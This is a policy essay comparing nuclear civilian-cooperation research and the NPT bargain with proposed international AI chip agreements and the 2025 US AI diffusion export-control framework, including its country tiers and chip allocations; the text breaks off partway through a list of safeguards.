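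*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), the best-known warning about civilian help, draws on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds too, so Fuhrmann concluded that any form of help can be misused. The usual explanation is that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme, so a government that already has engineers and laboratories may decide to build a bomb in a crisis that would not have persuaded it to start from nothing.

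An agreement is only a rough measure of help. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor in the period the data cover. Suppliers also choose their customers, and if they favour countries under threat, help and weapons programmes will be correlated even where the help made no difference. Fuhrmann's tests control for security threats, but records of disputes and rivalries only partly measure how threatened a government felt.

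The journal that published the article also printed responses from four scholars, with Fuhrmann's reply, as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010). One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had already studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance: transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. The transfers may not fully explain the pattern, because a government that obtains a reprocessing plant in secret usually wants a bomb already. Still, few people would doubt that a gift of bomb material helps, and none of this was the civilian trade that Article IV was meant to encourage.

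In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found more weapons activity among states that had received IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of work from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. But member states propose their own projects, and a state already considering weapons had a reason to ask for help with fuel. The finding does not extend to the agency's medical and farming projects.

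### Do power stations lead to bombs?

Miller considered only power reactors, either running or under construction, and left out research reactors and cooperation agreements. His data cover 6,198 country-years from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor in operation started a weapons programme in 0.17 per cent of years, against 0.25 per cent for countries without one. When he added reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, to 0.51 per cent against 0.20. These percentages rest on very few events. They imply about fifteen new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with a power reactor running or under construction, including one where a reactor was already running.

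Rich, industrialised countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and more able to build bombs, so Miller adjusted for industry, income and politics. He ran nine versions of the test. In seven, power programmes went with slightly fewer attempts at a bomb, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero. In the version that includes reactors under construction and adjusts for wealth and industry, a power programme went with 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. His main tests did not adjust for cooperation agreements or NPT membership, because a power programme might lead to weapons through them, and adjusting would hide that part of the effect.

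Among states that tried to build a bomb, having a nuclear power programme made little difference to whether they succeeded. Four of nine succeeded with a power programme and three of eight without one. North Korea is counted in the second group but could belong in the first, since an American-led consortium briefly began building a power reactor there in 2002. Because there are only seventeen cases, moving it would change the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and under 29 per cent without, making power programmes look much more helpful to states seeking a bomb.

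Miller's explanation for the weak link is political. A power programme brings in foreign contractors, inspectors and spies, so others are more likely to notice a weapons effort alongside it. He checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in about 15 per cent of assessments of countries with power programmes and 52 per cent of assessments of the others. They were hardly more accurate about the countries with power programmes, because they overestimated their progress 48 per cent of the time, but a supplier that overestimates a country's progress will act sooner. Countries with power programmes also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 9 per cent for the others.

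Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, and with such small numbers he cannot rule out a moderate effect. His result is still good evidence against the idea that power stations commonly lead to bombs. Twenty-eight countries had power programmes by 2009 without ever seeking a weapon. Fifteen countries with power programmes developed enrichment or reprocessing plants and went no further. Whether that counts as success depends on how much one minds a country being able to build a bomb at short notice.

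Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. CIRUS, a research reactor, counts as help in Fuhrmann's data but not as a power programme in Miller's. A country can learn a great deal from small transfers of training and equipment without gaining an industry it would be afraid to lose, whereas power stations make its government depend on suppliers it can't easily replace.

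### If only the uninterested join

Studies of whether the treaty itself reduced proliferation face a harder version of the same difficulty, because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries never want a bomb and the other ten do, and that a new treaty has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Eighty of the uninterested countries sign, since they give up nothing and earn goodwill. The remaining ten never get round to signing, and the ten that want a bomb stay out. Over the next twenty years, six of the countries that want a bomb start weapons programmes. A researcher would find no programmes among the 80 members and six among the 20 outsiders, or 30 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that the treaty had prevented proliferation.

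Real membership is more mixed. Some governments had weapons plans and joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies, and others joined and later had leaders who regretted it. Those are the states a treaty could affect. They all have a reason to claim they never wanted a bomb, so researchers can't simply sort them by whether they did. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, tallies thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

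In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to make the comparison fairer. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its observable circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar, including in that likelihood, and compared their behavior. In the invented example, this would mean setting aside the 80 contented members and looking at countries that wanted a bomb but joined anyway. The method would fail there because no country that wanted a bomb joined.

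Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. These figures come from a model fitted to the matched sample, so they are not comparable with Miller's much lower raw rates. As CSIS notes, the method can match countries only on what outsiders can see, and the most important factor, a government's wish for a bomb, may be secret. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Their study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained its members, and it is reasonable to believe the effect is real without trusting its exact size.

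Even if treaty membership had a large effect, civilian help might not be the cause. Membership also brings inspections, and a state that breaks its promise risks sanctions or attack. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the treaty's defenders mainly argue that it gives states better information about one another and that domestic politics helps hold governments to it. A treaty could do both without providing reactors. The same commentary observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is nearly an exception. It joined in 1985, and by 1992 the IAEA had concluded that it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

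### Did the states that kept their word get more help?

If the peaceful-use bargain worked as an exchange, suppliers should have given more to states that accepted the treaty's limits. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested something close to this with the same 2,000 agreements. It found that suppliers used civilian cooperation to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies and, where the supplier was a democracy, to support other democracies. It found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers were rewarding states for their commitment to non-proliferation.

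Miller's data fit this, since countries with power programmes were more likely than others to have a nuclear-armed ally. He also looked for cases in which suppliers had tried to stop a suspect country from building any power reactors. He names Libya and Iran, which both already had weapons programmes. The effort succeeded only in Libya.

The agreements in Fuhrmann's data end in 2000, only eight years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a general condition of new supply. Since then compliance has been close to an entry requirement, with the large exception of India. But because nearly every state meets this requirement, it does not decide who gets a reactor, on what credit, or how soon. Suppliers have continued to make those choices according to alliances and commercial interest, as the different terms for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia suggest. Several countries, including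 Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey, signed power agreements in the twentieth century, built nothing, and eventually turned to Russia, and their long membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not get them power stations any sooner.

Suppliers' strategic choice of recipients also weakens Fuhrmann's warning about civilian help. If suppliers preferred to help the enemies of their enemies, many recipients had serious rivals and therefore their own reasons for wanting a bomb.

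### When access gives a supplier leverage

A supplier's leverage depended first on whether the customer would keep needing supplies. Most power reactors use ordinary water and enriched fuel. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for them, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A customer that had spent billions on such a reactor had to keep buying fuel. India's reactor needed no such purchases, so its suppliers had lost most of their influence by the time it was running. With AI chips too, much will depend on whether a buyer needs the supplier again after delivery.

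Sweden, for example, became dependent on the United States without planning to. In the late 1940s its officials designed a nuclear power programme that would also yield plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, however, their heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have gone against the spirit of their agreement with Washington. Reactors that burned enriched fuel had also become cheaper, partly because the United States kept the price of that fuel low to attract other countries. Sweden switched to these reactors, which brought American inspections and made its plutonium less suitable for bombs. The switch was one of several reasons it gave up the idea of making weapons. France, by contrast, had chosen reactors that ran without imported supplies, and used them for both electricity and weapons.

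A customer's dependence gave the supplier little influence if the supplier was unwilling to use it. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. It did impose them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other foreign-policy aims took priority. South Africa's leaders faced sanctions also aimed at apartheid, and concluded that giving up the bomb would not end them. Threatening sanctions works only if the customer believes that the supplier will impose them, and will lift them once the customer complies.

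A supplier has less leverage when its customers can buy elsewhere. South Korea found the American threat much harder to evade because Canada backed the United States. By 2017 American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Miller therefore advises Washington not to insist that customers renounce enrichment, because they may buy from Russia instead and leave the United States with no influence over them. He thinks Washington could still use trade, finance and military ties, as it did in the sanctions that brought Iran to negotiate, though he is not certain of this.

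Volpe argues that offers of help can persuade a country to forgo enrichment and reprocessing only if they come before it has built the plants. He thought that Saudi Arabia and Jordan might still be open to an offer in 2017, but that Japan and South Korea were too far along. Rewards may also teach governments to show an interest in sensitive technology so that they can be rewarded for giving it up. But a mature civilian industry can itself become a restraint. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese nuclear officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because it might harm their plans for reprocessing.

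None of this leverage works on a country that builds its bomb outside the civilian trade. Scott Kemp has shown that states with modest technical skills can make centrifuges without foreign help, and most of those that did so escaped detection. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on buying a sizeable foreign reactor, preferably one for electricity. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment instead, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work.

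## What would states give and get in an AI version of the bargain?

The United States could press Taiwan in the 1970s because Taiwan would keep needing American fuel. Most proposals for an AI version of the peaceful-use bargain rely on a similar dependence, since a few firms in allied countries make the best chips and buyers need new ones every few years. The proposals differ on what suppliers should ask for in return. Some would have states forgo a dangerous kind of AI development, much as the NPT requires its non-nuclear members to forgo the bomb. Others would have states side with a group of democracies or help keep chips from China.

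### Regulation in return for benefits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from Eisenhower's speech. O'Keefe, a legal researcher who once worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies set up an organisation open to most states willing to keep its rules. Members would commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and non-proliferation.

Under the safety commitment, each member would hold frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) on its territory to common standards. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an autonomous system that people cannot control. Developers would test for dangerous abilities like these before release, and the agreement would not cover models without them. Governments would identify developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud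 computing.

Benefit-sharing would oblige the countries that gain most from AI to support the others, especially poorer members. A recipient might choose cheaper use of finished models, help adapting a model to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, help building its own expertise, or cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to take the lead in drafting these promises. He notes that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's assistance has fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

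Under the non-proliferation commitment, members would keep high-risk systems from outsiders through export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and model weights. They would also set security rules to prevent the theft of weights and might build restrictions into the chips.

The three commitments support one another. Benefits compensate members for regulating, and export controls stop outsiders from attracting developers with looser rules. An intergovernmental body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and police. The body could expel members that broke the rules, cutting them off from frontier hardware and software.

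On paper this is fairer than the NPT, because the United States would have to regulate its own companies to the same standard as everyone else. But expulsion would hurt a country that imports all its chips much more than it would hurt the United States, which designs most of them. Its allies could punish it only by withholding the manufacturing and machinery that American firms depend on, and they would have to agree to do so.

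O'Keefe's main warning is that if a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, sharing would help spread the systems that members were trying to control. He therefore asks for benefits that are "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Most items on his list seem to do well on only one of these criteria. Chips in a recipient's own data centre would give it the most independence, but they would keep working after it left, as India's CIRUS reactor did after Canada withdrew. A supplier can quickly end access to a model on its own servers, but a government might hesitate to build its health service around a model that a foreign company could switch off.

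He also notes that nobody knows whether inspectors could check compliance at a cost members would accept, and that a government building frontier AI for its own security will be harder to regulate than a company. He leaves open whether to admit China, though he expects the agreement to weaken seriously if China makes its own advanced chips and stays outside. He writes that the arrangement might at first look much like CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls against the communist bloc. CoCom existed to deny technology to particular countries, so a Chips for Peace that began that way would have to convince other countries that entry really depended on following its safety rules.

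### Access for friends

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries (the carrot) in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, its adversaries would do better to accept the same terms and "give up competing with democracies". Amodei describes the offer as a bit analogous to Atoms for Peace.

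An entente would be closer to the nuclear cooperation that followed Eisenhower's speech than to what he proposed. Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to take part, but Fuhrmann found that suppliers came to use civilian cooperation mostly to strengthen allies and court useful partners. An entente would make that practice an open policy.

A state that accepted Amodei's offer would not have to limit its own AI or admit inspectors. This would make the scheme easy to run, since nobody would need to check what was happening inside data centres. But Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country was supporting the coalition enough, so presumably the leading members would decide. A recipient could not be sure what would satisfy them, and an election in Washington might change what they required.

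Amodei is more specific about whom to refuse in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his follow-up of January 2026. He opposes selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He also sees some risk, though less than from China, in the large data centres that companies from democracies are building in less democratic countries, because a host government could seize them and use the AI inside. He doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception because he thinks even dictatorships might accept limits there. Those limits would apply to rivals too, but he does not make them a condition of access to chips.

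In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole approach as "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control an AI more capable than people, so whoever wins the race to build one would lose along with everyone else. If he is right, a coalition that hurries to build such a system creates the main danger itself, and sharing the benefits widely would not remove it.

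### A certificate to buy chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state until an International AI Agency had found that the state met the agency's safeguards. The state would need to regulate its largest training runs. Companies would tell the government about a run in advance, protect the weights from theft and share the results of safety tests, and later they might have to submit a risk assessment before starting a run. A state that failed could fix the problems and ask again.

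Belfield compares this condition with Article III of the NPT. The nuclear suppliers' Warsaw rule of 1992 is a closer match, because it also depends on what happens across the whole country. An earlier design by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also has an international body certify states' jurisdictions.

Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce the condition, for two reasons. First, the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Second, the chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them uncompetitive within a few years. A country that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying chips, as the owner of an ordinary power reactor must keep buying fuel. Suppliers have less leverage over a country that only wants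 to run existing models, since its old chips will still do that. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, arguing that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium.

The agreement would take effect in stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then keep a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and send auditors to make random checks. Later chips would include features such as a location test or an electronic licence that needs periodic renewal. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only after these steps.

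*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that this plan and others like it need technical checks that do not yet exist at the required standard, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The registry and audits don't require new technology, so suppliers could track where chips are well before they could verify how they are used. That would let suppliers enforce a ban on resale but not a limit on training.

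A certified state would get permission to buy chips, but the chip agreement itself promises no chips, credit or discount. The permission has value because export controls already restrict purchases. Belfield would also give the agency a second job of promoting research and sharing benefits, as the IAEA has. He accepts that critics may say the arrangement divides the world unfairly, as they say of the NPT, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their purchases. Controls also encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. China would probably stay outside the agency at first, though Belfield points out that the agreement would at least give it a path to advanced chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

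### Limits on everyone

A promise to forgo the AI equivalent of the bomb is vague until someone names that equivalent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) name superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that building superintelligence soon could well lead to human extinction. Inspectors cannot measure progress towards it directly, so the draft agreement limits the number of calculations used to train a model.

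The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train in 2019, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. Parties would also prohibit research that could make models more capable with less computation. They could keep using existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

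These limits would affect small laboratories as well as giant companies. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² operations in roughly a week, although they would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Parties would have to keep any larger cluster in a declared and monitored facility. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in any country. A Brazilian laboratory would therefore need approval from both to train a model for two weeks on those sixteen chips.

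In return, parties could own AI chips. Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and of refusal for sales to anyone else. Supply would not be guaranteed, because the agreement's Executive Council could cap the number of chips made each year, and owners would have to switch chips off if inspectors could not verify their use. Chipmaking equipment has no presumption of approval even between parties. The reason given in the notes to a parallel draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Nuclear suppliers have similarly sold reactors widely but held back enrichment plants.

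Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though the drafters suggest that members might end this too and stop outsiders from using AI models. Members could impose sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence and, if those failed, disrupt its work by other means. By comparison, India's main loss from staying outside the NPT was trade.

Scher and colleagues give the Executive Council two initial members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would be subject to limits that they could debate only by invitation. The book's companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties, and a conference in which every party has one vote. Under that draft, members may contribute to other members' safe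 use of AI but don't have to. Poorer countries would therefore have more say, but no stronger claim to assistance.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer plan from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would slow the leaders in AI without freezing everyone's models. 80,000 Hours (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would agree to prevent a sudden acceleration in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and would aim to reach superintelligence around 2040. Developers would publish their training methods and research so that companies in other countries could catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Other countries would gain access through published methods instead of chip shipments, and published methods, unlike chips, cannot be withdrawn.

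Kokotajlo wants the growth in computing power to be reversible if the deal collapses. One suggestion is that the United States put its new data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The host would get a large investment, but another government would already have a plan to destroy it. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that anything like it will happen.

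### One package or several

Most of these designs tie benefits to restraint. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), expect a less orderly arrangement, in which several overlapping institutions will probably share each of four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security.

Having separate bodies handle benefits and security may suit countries that want help with AI but aren't competing to build it. But it would make the help harder to use as an inducement. The NPT put the promised help and the obligations in one text. With two bodies, a government could accept the benefits and ignore the security body unless the two agreed to act together. Klein and Patrick themselves warn that fragmented institutions encourage forum shopping, in which dissatisfied governments turn to a friendlier body or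 create their own.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* favors a single regime that combines non-proliferation with norms of use, which it calls NPT+. It concludes that this is the only multilateral arrangement for powerful technologies with military uses that has a strong historical precedent, but cautions that AI may have characteristics that make the regime a poorer fit.

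### The terms side by side

| Proposal | What a state gets | What it gives up | Who checks | Who may join | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Subsidised models, computing capacity, expertise or cash | Lax rules for frontier AI; risky exports to non-members | Expert inspectors, other members, powerful states | Most states; China undecided | No frontier chips or high-risk models |
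| Entente | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Neutrality; for rivals, competing with democracies | Nobody named | Supporters of the coalition | Blocked chips and a superior military |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy advanced chips in quantity | Lax rules for frontier training | International AI Agency | States the agency certifies; probably not China at first | No large purchases |
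| Draft superintelligence agreement | Chips and existing AI, under monitoring | Large training runs and some research | Technical body; American and Chinese inspectors | All states | Chip sales presumed refused; possible sanctions |
| Plan A | Published research and a chance to catch up | Runaway AI development and research secrecy | Governments check one another | The United States and China, then other AI and chip powers | Can also use published research |

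The proposals differ most over whether China could qualify by changing what it does with AI. The superintelligence draft and Plan A make China a founder, while the entente would require it to stop competing. The difference matters as much to buyers on good terms with both the United States and China. Indonesia or Kenya could accept a ban on dangerous training and keep trading with both, but would have to choose between them if getting chips required joining a coalition.

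Most countries would give up little by making a promise about training. Belfield estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Few governments could consider this, so most would be promising not to do something they had never planned, like the many NPT members that never wanted a bomb. Their main concessions would be admitting inspectors to their data centres, paying for a capable regulator and perhaps losing some freedom to choose suppliers. The promise would restrain only a few countries, such as the Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy and might host a foreign developer's largest runs.

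All of these designs come from people working in the United States or Britain, and O'Keefe is unusual among them in wanting recipients to help write the terms from the start. Recipients might ask for limits on other countries' AI rather than for chips. Harries thought that governments accepted the NPT mainly because it restrained their neighbours, and a government worried about catastrophic AI would be most concerned about the United States and China, whose companies train the largest models. Certifying importers would not reduce that risk if exporters could train whatever they liked. Belfield and O'Keefe both expect supplier states to regulate their own companies. Scher and colleagues would halt the two leaders outright, but concede that neither government is worried enough to agree.

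## How did the 2025 US framework sort countries and ration AI chips?

The US government wrote its own scheme before any of the proposals for an AI bargain had been adopted. BIS issued the diffusion framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, then exempted, limited or refused buyers according to where they and their parent companies were based. BIS never enforced it. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the agency announced under President Donald Trump that it would rescind the framework and told its officers not to enforce it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

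### The drafters' reasoning

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes the reasons for the rule. US officials judged that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons, strengthen cyberattacks and help governments watch their citizens. The same models could improve medicine, schooling and climate forecasts, and BIS expected foreign companies to find uses that American ones would miss. Selling chips to any country, even an ally, raised the chance that someone would steal them or pass them on. Refusing to sell would lose these benefits and hurt American companies, which needed data centres abroad to serve customers there.

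Eisenhower had described a similar mixture of danger and promise in 1953, but he wanted an international agency to manage it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the decisions in Washington. It worked out the framework with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and used a legal exemption to publish the rule without first asking for public comment. Foreign governments, like anyone else, could comment formally only after publication. BIS had received 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

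The drafters chose to control chips because training the best models took clusters of thousands of chips working together for months. Earlier rules already restricted even small sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. But Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls, so BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world. For most countries outside the closest allies, it focused on large clusters. It aimed to keep even the largest clusters of approved companies there about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The delay would give officials time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to build protections, before the ability to make such models spread.

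American leadership was also an aim in its own right. In a RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the framework as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the market in powerful AI. BIS wrote that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead, so the framework would have served a commercial purpose even if no chip had ever leaked to China.

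### A unit for counting compute

BIS set the framework's limits in TPP, which it calculates with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and BIS counts each step as two operations. An H100 scores about 15,800 on both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

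The framework's worldwide licence requirement kept the existing TPP threshold of 4,800. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they packed enough performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Powerful graphics chips sold for gaming could still be exported freely to most of the world. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, not memory or the connections between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains or runs a model. However, regulators can calculate it from a data sheet and a purchase order.

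### The three groups

The names tier 1, tier 2 and tier 3 come from commentators. A supplement to the rule lists the destinations BIS trusted most, and BIS used its existing lists to identify those it trusted least.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could buy any number of chips without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were both based in Tier 1. It had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the group without permission, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model at the framework's frontier threshold. The seller had to file that promise with BIS once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

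BIS stated two conditions for membership. The government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. Customs officials could gather evidence on the first condition, but the second is a judgement about political alignment. BIS did not publish its assessment of any country. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires full-scope safeguards, which a government can accept and the IAEA can confirm.

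The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in tier 1. The other 17 included Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states, although goods normally move between EU countries without customs checks. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It infers that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls closely matched its own, and doubted whether some otherwise dependable allies could enforce such controls. The rule offered no procedure for moving up to tier 1, and CSIS urged the government to set clear requirements for at least an intermediate group.

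Tier 3 consisted of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with Macau. BIS kept its existing presumption of refusing licences for the controlled data-centre chips. The policy applied to companies with a parent in tier 3 wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

All other countries were in tier 2, which put India, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore in the same group as Yemen. Some would have gained from the framework. Buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any purchase of such chips since October 2023, and CSIS notes that the framework gave them a predictable way to get some. But countries that had bought freely until then faced a ceiling for the first time.

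### How a tier 2 country could get chips

There were four main ways for a buyer in tier 2 to own controlled chips.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | Buyer certifies its total; BIS receives notice |
| Country allocation | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Licence for each sale |
| Allocation raised by government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country for 2025 to 2027 | 99,800 | Government promises to protect the chips |
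| National validated end user | 633 million per company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Company passes vetting and accepts security and reporting duties |

The exception for small orders let universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses buy chips without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the final owner, not through a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment of at least 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). BIS counted all subsidiaries' orders toward a single limit for the ultimate parent company. According to CSIS, these chips did not count against the country allocation. BIS did not limit how many buyers in a country could use the exception.

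Larger orders needed licences, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country reached 790 million TPP and then refuse. This cap covered all three years combined, and lost, broken or resold chips stopped counting towards it. Every country had the same cap whatever its size, which came to one H100 for about 29,000 people in India and one for fewer than 30 in Estonia. CSIS notes that licences would be first come, first served, so a government might have to step in to stop one private buyer from using the whole allocation.

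A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100 per cent if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule included a list for countries that had given these assurances, which was empty when the rule came out. BIS did not specify what the assurances should contain. This provision comes closest in the framework to the peaceful-use bargain, since a government would make commitments and receive more technology in return. Unlike a 123 agreement, it came with no statutory list of conditions and no review by Congress, and a government could gain at most another 50,000 chips.

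A company could get more chips by becoming a national validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this status separately for each country where the company wanted to operate, and several companies could hold it in the same country. Any company could apply unless it or its parent was based in tier 3. A validated company's limit rose every quarter until 2027, from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026. Chips sold to the company counted against this limit, not the country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

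The company's government might still have to take part. Under one paragraph of the rule, a national validated end user was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with Washington, but another paragraph provided that officials "may" seek assurances first. If either government cancelled such an arrangement, the company could lose its status.

### American clouds abroad

Companies based in tier 1 could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval covered data centres everywhere outside tier 3, and BIS said it would decide a complete application within 30 days where appropriate. An approved company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location.

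Universal validated end user status suited the large American cloud companies, but it limited where they could put their chips. A company with this status had to keep at least 75 per cent of its total AI computing power in tier 1 countries, including the United States, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS counted the chips of the whole corporate group, including parents and subsidiaries, towards the total.

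The limits were percentages, so a company could add chips abroad as it added them at home, whereas a tier 2 country's allocation stayed fixed until the end of 2027. The limits were also close to the existing distribution of capacity. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that at the time more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and over three-quarters was in tier 1.

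### What validated companies had to do

Universal and national validated end users had to follow largely the same safeguards, which BIS set out in 19 numbered paragraphs:

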